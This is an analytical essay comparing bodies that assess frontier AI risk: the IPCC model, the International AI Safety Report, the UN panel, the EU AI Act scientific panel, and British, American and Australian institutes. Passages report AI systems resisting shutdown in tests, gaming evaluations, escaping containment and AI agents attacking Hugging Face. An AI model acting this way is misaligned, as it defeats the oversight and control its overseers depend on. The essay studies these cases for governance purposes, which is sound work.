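The IPCC does no research of its own. Its authors assess what others have published, and they aim to inform policy without prescribing it. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, treats the procedure as a model for AI. An assessment goes through six steps:

1. Experts draft an outline and governments approve it, so governments help to set the questions before scientists write any answers.
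2. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, with a CV, a list of publications and a field of expertise for each. For the sixth assessment they put forward 2,858 people.
3. A bureau of scientists, whom the governments elect, picks the authors. It looks first for expertise, then for a balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines. In the sixth assessment it chose 721 people, about one nominee in four.
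4. The authors write in three working groups, on the physical science, on the effects of climate change, and on ways to limit it.
5. Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments, of which the latest physical science volume received about 78,000.
6. Government delegates meet the authors and go through the summary for policymakers line by line. The authors can veto a change that misrepresents the science. Governments accept the long chapters behind the summary as a whole, without editing them.

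Bommasani gives the interval between assessments as five years, but the latest cycle began in October 2015 and ended with a synthesis report in March 2023. The physical science volume alone took about three and a half years from the choice of authors to publication, and its authors could not use studies accepted after January 2021, six months before it appeared.

The authors reach agreement by argument rather than by voting. When they cannot agree, they can describe the competing interpretations. They express uncertainty in terms with fixed meanings.

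| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes how good and how consistent the evidence is. This lets authors distinguish a calculated 50% chance from one that merely reflects ignorance.

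An AI panel could adopt the confidence scale almost unchanged, but the probability terms are too coarse for catastrophes. Chances of 2% and 8% are both "very unlikely", although the difference could decide whether an expensive precaution is worth taking. Readers also misunderstand the terms. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, people tended to interpret "very likely" as well below 90%, even when they could look up the definition. The panel should therefore print the number next to the term each time.

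### The glacier error and the 2010 review

In 2007 the IPCC's volume on the effects of climate change stated that the Himalayan glaciers had a "very high" likelihood of disappearing by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. This was physically absurd, because many of the glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and they were thinning by less than a metre a year on average.

The authors had taken the date from a report by WWF, a conservation group, which had taken it from a magazine article about one glaciologist's speculation. Reviewers queried the passage, but the date stayed in. In November 2009, a paper for the Indian government disputed the IPCC's account of the glaciers, and the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed the paper as "voodoo science". Two months later the IPCC admitted the mistake.

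The claim was in a regional chapter but not in the summary, so delegates had not checked it line by line. Several rounds of review failed to stop it because nobody traced the number to its source. For an AI panel, this is a better argument for employing a few fact-checkers than for adding another round of comments.

Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. In August 2010 the council reported that the process was successful overall, but that IPCC authors had not always considered review comments properly and had sometimes expressed high confidence in vague statements backed by little evidence. The IPCC also had no conflict-of-interest policy, 22 years after it was founded. It adopted one in 2011, and its experts must now declare their interests before they start work.

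### Whether agreement makes findings too cautious

Bommasani admires the IPCC but reports a criticism by climate researchers that authors who need to agree will concentrate on expected outcomes they can quantify, and may leave out or play down the extremes. For example, the IPCC's 2007 sea-level forecast gave a range of 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century. This excluded any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow, because the authors did not think they understood it well enough to estimate. They said so in the report, but a coastal planner who looked only at the range would have missed the most dangerous possibility.

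The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2035, and six say 1%, two say 10% and two say 30%. All ten could sign a statement that the catastrophe is "unlikely". Their median estimate is 1% and their average is 8.6%. A precaution that costs a twentieth of the loss it would prevent is worth taking at 8.6% but not at 1%, so an official who sees only the word "unlikely" can't tell whether to take it. The average may be wrong, since the two highest estimates account for most of it, but an official who sees all ten can ask those two experts for their reasons. Bommasani notes that AI experts disagree most about these extreme risks.

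Governments can also make an assessment more cautious. In 2014, delegates removed figures from a summary on limiting climate change because the figures grouped countries' emissions by income, which might have affected negotiations over who should cut emissions. The figures remained in the full report, which far fewer politicians read.

Defenders of approval reply that it commits governments to the findings. Governments that have endorsed a summary are not supposed to reopen its contents in the UN climate talks, and Bommasani cites research that describes a "perceived binding force". A minister cannot easily call a sentence biased if the ministry's own delegate accepted it. But this commitment has limits. In December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" a report whose summary governments had approved two months earlier. In January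 2026, the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC.

The sixth assessment suggests that the problem of caution can be partly solved. It gave a likely range for sea-level rise and added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. Governments approved that sentence. A panel can agree on a text without hiding extreme outcomes if it makes a point of reporting what it cannot rule out.

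Line-by-line approval would still be a poor choice for frontier AI. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading models, so two governments could block unwelcome sentences about their own industries. An AI panel can get part of the benefit without letting governments block sentences by publishing their comments with the authors' replies and asking each government to state in writing which findings it rejects and why.

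### The International AI Safety Report

The first large attempt to do similar work for AI began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Britain, in November 2023. Governments there commissioned a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris.

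According to Bommasani, 96 experts contributed to the full edition, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Governments could therefore comment through their advisers, but the independent experts who wrote the report had the final say over its content.

The report's authors may use work that has not been peer reviewed. They judge a source by its originality, its impact and its openness about methods, earlier work, limitations and opposing views. This rule is sensible for AI because much of the best evidence is in developers' own documents and journals publish too slowly. The 2035 glacier date would probably have failed the test, since a magazine article about a speculation has no methods to disclose. But the rule depends heavily on the authors' judgement, and a company can describe its methods in detail while leaving out an awkward result.

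Where experts disagree, the report describes the competing views. On loss of control, the 2025 edition said that some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because of its severity. That is honest, but a reader cannot tell how many experts held each view or what probability they meant by "modest". Bommasani therefore regards the report as a synthesis of evidence that identifies existing agreement and does little to create more. One such point of agreement is that people should judge openly released models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what anyone could already do with other tools.

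The team soon found a yearly report too slow and published two short updates, in October and November 2025. The second full edition followed in February 2026, before a summit in New Delhi, with contributions from more than 100 experts. About 30 countries and international organisations backed it, including Britain, China and the EU. The United States declined, although it had backed the 2025 edition. The largest AI companies are American, so the report lost the support of the government with the most power over them.

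Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) summarises a session in New Delhi where Bengio said the main change since the 2025 edition was the rise of AI agents. These agents can work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with one another, which leaves people with less oversight.

### The UN panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, on the recommendation of an earlier UN advisory body. More than 2,600 people applied. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Such appointments often pass without a vote, but the United States requested a recorded one and opposed the list, calling the panel an overreach by the UN. The Assembly approved the list 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United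 States in opposition. Members serve three-year terms, until 11 February 2029, according to Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington.

China, Germany and the United States have two members each on the panel, and 34 other countries have one each. The two chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The range of countries makes it harder to dismiss the panel as the voice of a few rich ones, but it also means that fewer members specialize in frontier models. Frontier risk is only part of the panel's subject, which also includes education, farming, jobs, languages and children's rights.

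The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) describes a fragile balance in such bodies between governments, which want assessments that fit political realities, and scientists, who need freedom from political influence. Institutions that fail to keep this balance lose their authority. The UN panel leans further towards independence than the IPCC does. Governments appointed its members, but neither governments nor the UN approve its findings.

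| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of experts | Nominations by governments and observers; an elected bureau chooses | An independent chair and writing team; governments nominate advisers | Open applications; the General Assembly appoints |
| Governments' control of the text | They approve the summary line by line | They comment through advisers | None |
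| Treatment of disagreement | Defined terms and alternative interpretations | Description of competing views | "Broad consensus", without named dissent |
| Full reports | Every five to eight years | Roughly yearly | Yearly |
| Faster publications | Special reports, which still take years | Short updates | Thematic briefs |

The resolution that created the panel restricts it to the non-military domain. The panel considers even the malicious use of chemical and biological technology outside its mandate where that use concerns the military. A government would therefore need another source to assess whether a frontier model could help another state's army.

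### What the UN panel has said about frontier risk

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. The panel (2026) states that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking. It finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratory tests, models violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Models are also getting better at recognising tests and can produce misleading results. Companies design most safety tests of their own models and set their own danger thresholds, without outside verification. Government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share.

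These findings are useful to a minister who has assumed that somebody independent is already checking. But the panel attaches no probability to losing control of AI systems, saying only that the risk grows significantly as they gain autonomy. It gives examples of questions on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, productivity and how far AI would help private groups make biological weapons. The examples do not include loss of control, even though specialists are deeply divided about it.

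The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. The report says it represents a broad consensus and that no member has to endorse every point, but it does not say who dissents or on what. Some passages read like two positions placed side by side. The report praises the outside scrutiny and local adaptation that openly released models allow, and elsewhere notes that their developers can do almost nothing to prevent misuse. It does not say which consideration matters more, and a reader cannot tell whether the members disagreed about this or did not discuss it.

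Differences of emphasis were easier to see when members spoke for themselves. In the United Nations' announcement of the report (2026), Ressa said the risks "to our species" were too high, which is much stronger than the report's own wording. In September, a journalist asked members about a former Anthropic employee's claim that AI developers believed their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026), Joelle Barral, a member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa objected to a debate in which AI either kills everyone or hardly matters. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said experts still disagree about the extrapolation.

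Barral's point is reasonable, but she works for a company whose products the panel assesses, and readers will wonder how much that matters. If the panel published each member's private estimates and interests, readers would know how many members considered a severe loss of control likely.

The panel's first thematic brief, on 21 September, covered the OpenAI agents' July attack on Hugging Face and defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Bengio on the three conditions researchers had warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

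The brief separates what happened from what more capable agents might do. It neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats this uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. This is how an assessor should handle an incident that is real evidence but only a single case. The press release is less careful. It says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and newspapers were always likely to prefer that sentence to the brief's more careful wording.

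The brief seems to be the panel's latest publication, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres called for an international framework with credible, independent oversight, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). He also asked for comparable assessments and common terminology. The panel could contribute to that with little effort by defining its own probability terms.

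### The proposal to use the NeurIPS conference

Bommasani wants to give part of this work to AI researchers. NeurIPS, held each December, is the field's leading conference. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, and researchers submitted over 25,000 papers in 2025. Bommasani distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it, and bringing scientists to agree on what it means. Many people do the first, and the International AI Safety Report does the second, but when he wrote the paper, before the UN panel existed, he knew of no established process for the third.

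He suggests three inexpensive trials:

- A standing working group would meet throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference.
- A special track would invite papers that survey scientists' views or explain why studies conflict.
- The main programme would include debates on disputed questions, with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

His two sample topics are well chosen. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to use evaluations "reflecting the state of the art", but scientists have not agreed which evaluations qualify. They also disagree about whether legal thresholds should be based on the computing power used to train a model. Some consider this workable, some think computing power is a poor guide to risk, and others would use it only with other measures.

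Bommasani expects colleagues to object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy and that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on policy, and that climate scientists also disagreed strongly before years of work brought them closer. People who disagree about the danger can still agree on how to measure it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting in May, offers some support for this. Its participants agreed on research priorities, which is easier than agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

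Industry influence is a more serious problem. Bommasani acknowledges that companies fund much of NeurIPS, send many of its participants and are represented in its leadership, but thinks that rules like those for reviewing papers could manage this. However, an editor can replace a reviewer who has a conflict of interest, while a statement on behalf of the whole field has to include people with a stake in AI companies. Most participants also have no experience testing models for dangerous abilities. NeurIPS would be a good place to settle whether a test measures what its designers claim, but a much worse one to judge whether AI will escape control. A UN or national panel could rely on its findings about tests.

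### Keeping up with new models

The UN panel's preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, illustrated the danger of cyberattacks with an Anthropic model from April. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Later that month, *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a single newsletter issue, covered new models from three developers. By 1 September, GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level.

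Such evidence ages quickly. The panel itself cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading models can complete doubles every four to seven months. If the evidence in a yearly report is six months old on publication, it will be 18 months old when the next report replaces it. At those rates, leading models would by then be able to complete tasks 6 to 23 times as long. By contrast, the planet warms by less than 0.2°C during a seven-year IPCC cycle, so most of the IPCC's main findings remain usable until the next assessment.

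Other findings about AI last longer. The statement that reliable methods of control are lacking was at most three weeks old when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, and the attack made it more relevant. The findings that developers set their own thresholds and that most countries cannot assess frontier models will also stay true until someone changes that. A yearly report cannot keep up with what the best model can do, but it can keep up with knowledge about why control fails, how trustworthy the tests are and who has access to the evidence.

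A panel for slow risks should leave measurements of the newest models to the organisations that test them, and use its yearly report to explain what patterns in the results imply. Beside each main finding, the report should state what would make that finding out of date, such as a model completing month-long research projects without help. When that happens, a few members can write a short update before the next report.

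The brief on Hugging Face took about ten weeks, which is fast enough for deciding whether an incident changes the long-term risk but too slow to help an official who needs advice on the day of the attack. Updates add work, and the International AI Safety Report already occupies more than a hundred people for many months. They also leave less time for review, and the UN panel published its brief unedited. A panel can reduce the danger of another error like the 2035 figure by keeping updates to a few pages and having someone outside the drafting group trace every important number to its source. When an update changes a probability, it should print the old figure beside the new one and name the evidence behind the change.

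## Giving the task to a public institute or a panel set up by law

A panel that reports once a year has to get measurements of new models from others, and governments can supply them through their own organisations. The EU set up a panel of outside experts by law. Britain and the United States hired testers and asked companies to give them access. Australia plans a regulator advised by a safety institute.

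### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces those rules with help from a scientific panel established under Article 68 of the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel's tasks include warning of dangerous models, helping to develop tests and advising on which models pose a systemic risk. National authorities can also ask it for support, and its members may evaluate models for the Commission.

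The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's working rules. The panel has at most 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission chooses them from people who answer a public call, and appoints the chair on the members' recommendation. For each task it can name a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors.

Members serve in a personal capacity. During their term they may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any other interest, their own or a close relative's, that people might reasonably think compromises their independence. The Commission publishes these declarations.

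Of the three hypothetical candidates for an expert body, this rule excludes the developer's engineer until she resigns and allows the professor. The safety researcher is a harder case because nonprofits that test models often have agreements with the companies that make them. The Commission has to decide which contracts matter under the phrase "could affect", so it should publish its reasons when it admits someone who has a contract with a developer.

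### What the national quotas cost

The regulation requires one to three panel members from each of the 27 EU states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Nationals of these 30 countries must also make up at least four-fifths of the panel. With 60 members, that means at least 48 seats, which leaves at most 12 for the rest of the world, including the United States, Britain, Canada and China.

Zenner (2025), an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, objected to these quotas in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, before the Commission had chosen anyone. He says national governments could insist on quotas because the regulation needed their approval. Advanced AI is a young field, and he doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have an expert ready for the job. Earlier EU expert groups had consisted of generalists who knew public policy but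 did not work closely with the technology, with mixed results. He wanted the panel to include third-party evaluators and people in their twenties and thirties who work on frontier models. He also pointed out that the Commission can leave a country out if it has no qualified applicant, or if including it would leave gaps in the panel's expertise.

The Commission hardly needed the exception. Its European Commission list of members, appointed in June 2026, includes nationals of all 27 EU states, Iceland and Norway, though nobody from Liechtenstein. They hold 49 seats, one more than the minimum. (Zenner counted Switzerland towards the 80%, but under the regulation the panel's Swiss member belongs with the other 11.)

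The list is better than Zenner feared. It includes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the evaluator Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk, who has worked at METR. The quotas are based on nationality, so they don't exclude the many European specialists who work in London or California. Hobbhahn fills a German place and Wijk a Swedish one. Lithuania, with fewer than 3 million people, has two members. But the list doesn't show which better-qualified Americans or Britons lost a place to someone from an under-represented country.

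There is a reasonable case for accepting some loss. National authorities enforce other parts of the Act and can call on the panel. Designation is also meant to get governments to accept the panel's warnings, and a government will find it harder to dismiss a warning as foreign if one of its own nationals can explain it on the evening news.

The loss also depends on the panel's task. Weaker members do no harm when three members analyse a model, because the Commission can pick the three best suited to the work, but their votes count as much as anyone else's when the panel votes on a warning. Founders who need quotas for political reasons could apply them to the full panel and leave votes on warnings to a smaller group with experience of testing models.

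### How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert is a formal warning from the panel to the AI Office about a general-purpose AI model. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send one if it has reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. Those conditions concern high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes a model has once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it. The Commission can also decide that a model trained with less computation has equivalent capabilities.

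"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, which suits a warning. But the risk has to be concrete and identifiable, so the first ground is a much better fit for a claim that a particular model can break into power grids than for a claim that AI may escape control within a decade.

An alert goes through up to four steps:

1. Members start work on it. They can do so on their own initiative, without waiting for a request from the Commission.
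2. If the rapporteur needs a developer's documents, a third of the members (20 of 60) must support asking for them. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and it can refuse.
3. More than half of the members, at least 31 of 60, vote to issue the alert. It must state the facts, the reasons and whom to contact at the company.
4. The AI Office has another two weeks to decide whether to act or to close the alert. Before acting, it informs a board of representatives from the member states.

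If it acts, the Commission can demand information from the developer, evaluate the model and require changes. At the extreme, it can restrict the model or take it off the EU market. It has been able to use these powers in full only since 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The panel assesses the risk, but the Commission manages it and can decide not to use any of these powers after an alert.

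The procedure is slow for an emergency. The AI Office's two decisions can take four weeks in total, not counting the panel's own work or the developer's time to answer. Each two-week period begins only when the office has a complete file, and the office can ask for more information at any time before it decides. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to declaring GPT-6 Astra Critical, even though it already had the model and all the evidence.

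Confidentiality creates a second problem, because only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see the documents a developer hands over. If all three support an alert, at least 28 of the 31 votes must come from people who rely on their account. By Goldman's argument about followers, such a vote may provide little more evidence than the opinions of three people. The panel could allow a few more members to read the file and should report their views separately from the total.

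The rules on pay are also odd. Members receive a fee for tasks that the AI Office requests, but they can expect only expenses for alerts they prepare on their own initiative, even though this is where their independence from the AI Office matters most. The EU could remove this disincentive cheaply by paying for any alert that a minimum number of members agree to investigate.

The public also might not hear of an alert. The panel's secretariat, staffed by the Commission, must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless doing so would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests, but this rule does not mention alerts by name. If the AI Office closed an alert quietly, outsiders might never be able to judge whether it was right to do so. The Office should at least publish the date, the model and the outcome.

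### The panel's first six months

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from that August until its own enforcement powers began a year later. The panel had no members until June 2026, so it could not have issued any alerts for the first ten months of that period.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about six weeks after the Commission announced the panel's members. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October, almost three months after the attack.

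The panel's members then supplied questions for further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every case in which a model had broken out of containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. At the meeting on 23 November, the first in person, members were still deciding the scope of their work on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

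By the end of November the Commission had announced no qualified alert. The AI Office was already investigating, so an alert about the same incidents would have added little, and its absence doesn't show that the panel had found the models safe. But the panel has so far advised an office that had noticed the problem by itself, and nobody has yet seen whether it can warn the office of a problem the office doesn't expect.

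The law may also not cover some of the most worrying models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports questions about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market, so a model that causes harm while only its developer is using it could fall outside the panel's remit.

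According to an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for example on computing power and test results. A panel of part-time experts cannot do much of that checking itself.

One member of the panel, Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the UN panel and leads the International AI Safety Report. He is an obvious choice for each role, but if all three bodies give the same warning, a minister should not count it as three independent opinions.

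### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain began by hiring testers rather than passing a law. In 2023 the government put £100 million into a taskforce on frontier AI, which became the AI Safety Institute later that year and the AI Security Institute in 2025. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful AI models. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), says it has more than a hundred technical experts. They build and run tests full-time, which gives them practice that members of the EU panel can only get elsewhere.

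Some of those tests take place on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 the institute published results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced days earlier. One range required 32 steps to take over a company's network, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. In May, the institute reported that a newer version had also completed a second range, which imitates an industrial control system.

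This is close to what an authority on threshold claims should provide. The institute named the model, described the task, and published quickly enough for officials to use the result. It also warned that the simulated networks had no active defenders, so the result did not show that the model could break into well-protected systems. A minister could have used the result to decide whether the model had met a threshold of "can take over a weakly defended company network without help", but not one of "can defeat a well-defended bank".

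Ten attempts are enough to prove to an official that a model has a skill, but they measure its reliability poorly. With 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Estimating how often real attacks will succeed takes many more attempts, on several networks, with people defending them.

The institute's letter of November 2026 was about a slow, contested risk. Its directors' experience of testing models gives them less of an advantage in predicting the next ten years than in assessing a model they have examined. The letter became public because the Prime Minister's office released it. No statute guarantees the institute the right to publish a finding that ministers would prefer to keep private.

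### When another government can stop the tests

Developers give the institute access voluntarily. This arrangement failed in September 2026, when the Trump administration asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release. The request had little to do with the British government or the institute's work. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

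Reports differ on how binding this was. A Reuters story in The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, calls it a request, while a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit describes a policy requiring White House approval first. The difference may have mattered little to the companies, because developers had good reason to comply even with a request. Earlier in the year, the same administration had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

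The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the decision, and Reuters repeated the story without confirmation from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic. The next day Narayan announced that Britain would again be able to test leading models before release. He told Bloomberg he was very confident of this, but said anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

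A British law requiring access would help if a company did not want to cooperate. It would help less if the company's own government forbade cooperation, because the company would then have to break one country's law or leave the British market. A company could credibly threaten to leave a medium-sized market like Britain's. An agreement between governments, including a commitment to give notice before stopping tests, would therefore be worth having alongside a law.

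In his speech Narayan compared the present task with the creation of the factory inspectorate in 1833. Parliament's earlier laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so it appointed four inspectors. The comparison is a good argument for hiring experts, and also an argument against relying on goodwill, since the Factory Act of 1833 gave the inspectors the right to enter a mill without the owner's consent.

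As long as access is voluntary, the institute should publish a list of the models it has asked to test, with the date of each request and the developer's answer. Otherwise, if the institute says nothing about a model, the public may assume the model passed when the institute never had access to it.

### The American centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. It began in 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute. In August of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their models before and after release. The journalist Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding.

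In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its main tasks. These became serving as the industry's point of contact in government, testing models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assessing foreign AI systems. The new mandate still covers much of what an authority on frontier risk would need to examine. But the centre is also expected to help the industry it tests, and an assessor with both duties may hesitate to publish a result that damages an American company.

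Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for 2024. Published figures for the centre's yearly budget since then range from $10 million to $15 million, perhaps because some writers cite approved funding and others proposed funding. Even $15 million is a small sum for testing models on which companies spend billions.

The centre's best-known publication shows both its competence and its dependence on politics. In September 2025 it reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were less capable than leading American ones and much easier for attackers to hijack. The tests were detailed enough for other researchers to criticise. But the commerce secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance, which gave readers abroad a reason to doubt findings that may have been sound. By November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had published no new research, which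 made it difficult to use as a reference even for Americans.

### Mandatory tests and missed deadlines

Some American politicians want to replace voluntary access with compulsory tests. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would have the Energy Department run a testing programme. Developers that released an advanced model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Amodei's outline would go further by letting the government block a model that fails. The voluntary White House accord relies on outside auditors instead.

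Any law of this kind needs a rule for what happens if the agency misses its deadline, and existing American law has two models. A drug company that wants to test a new medicine on people sends its plan to the Food and Drug Administration and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. To sell the medicine, it must wait for approval, however long that takes.

If lawmakers choose the first rule for AI, an underfunded agency will let models through untested. Suppose it can complete ten reviews in a quarter and receives fifteen models. Five will go on sale without a review, and nothing ensures that they will be the five safest. Developers could exploit this by all submitting at once, or by sending testers more documents than they can read just before the deadline. Starting the clock only when the file is complete, as the EU does, prevents the late flood of documents but lets an agency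 delay the start by continuing to ask questions.

If lawmakers choose the second rule, the five models wait. That is safer with respect to those models, but it gives the agency little reason to hurry and may keep a useful model from hospitals or people defending computer networks. Officials would face heavy pressure to approve whatever the most powerful company had submitted.

A rule between these two would be better for frontier AI. The agency could have a fixed period and one extension, which it must justify publicly. If it still had no result, the developer could supply the model to a limited group of customers while the tests continued, keeping logs that the agency could inspect. Officials should label the model "not assessed" so that no one mistakes a missed deadline for a pass.

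A deadline before public release also comes too late for some dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a company's own test. If lawmakers want an assessor to catch such failures, they should require developers to submit a model when they first give it access to tools and the internet, even if only employees use it.

### Australia's planned regulator

After OpenAI agents got into a government health website, the Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate compulsory protections for frontier AI. Under the plan, as described in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, a new regulator would enforce the rules with "significant penalties", and the country's AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise.

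Companies that want to operate in Australia would have to keep their models secure during development and deployment, manage serious risks and publish their safety frameworks. They would also have to allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly and adapt to new standards. All six duties match early advice from a parliamentary committee.

Separating the institute from the regulator keeps the assessment of a risk apart from the decision about what to do. This will work only if the institute can publish its findings even when the regulator decides to do nothing. If its reports go to the regulator in confidence, the public will see only the final decision and cannot tell the scientific judgement from the political one.

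The government has not yet settled many details the plan needs to be useful to someone facing an alarm. Piper Alderman lists open questions including which companies the law will cover, what independent evaluation will involve, what counts as an incident and how fast "rapidly" is. The announcement also leaves out a committee proposal to widen "limited use protections", which restrict how officials can use a company's voluntary disclosures against it in enforcement. The government has agreed to explore similar protections for incident reports. These would probably lead companies to report more near misses, which any assessor needs, but protections that are too generous could let a company escape punishment for negligence by reporting it first.

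Australia has even less market power than Britain. A developer that finds the duties too heavy might leave, and Australians would still face attacks by AI agents running elsewhere. The law would be more effective if European or British officials also accepted its tests, so that a company had to go through them only once.

### Comparing the four

| | EU scientific panel | British institute | American centre | Australian plan |
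|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The AI Act and a 2025 regulation | Set up by the government, without a statute | Set up by the Commerce Department | Legislation announced but not drafted |
| Access | The Commission can demand it for the panel; gaps possible before release | Voluntary; restored in October 2026 | Voluntary agreements | Companies would have to allow independent evaluation |
| Speed | Two weeks for each AI Office decision, plus the panel's own work | Has published results within days of a model's announcement | No fixed deadline | Not settled |
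| Independence from ministers | Outside experts, but the Commission appoints them and handles their alerts | Officials inside a ministry | Officials under the commerce secretary | Not settled |
| Power to speak publicly | Must publish opinions, with exceptions; alerts not named | Publishes findings, but has no legal right to | Had stopped publishing research by November 2026 | Not settled |

For a rapid claim, such as an attack in progress, the British institute is the strongest of the three existing bodies because its staff can start work the same day, while the EU panel's procedure is too slow. For a threshold claim, the institute has better testers but the EU has a stronger right to demand evidence, so each would benefit from what the other has. For example, the EU could hire full-time testers for the panel to send to a developer, and Britain could give its institute a legal right to enter.

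On slow, contested risks, the EU panel's range of members is an advantage, and its two-week deadlines matter less. But it can issue a formal warning only about a concrete risk from a particular model, so it would have to express a broader concern as an ordinary opinion.

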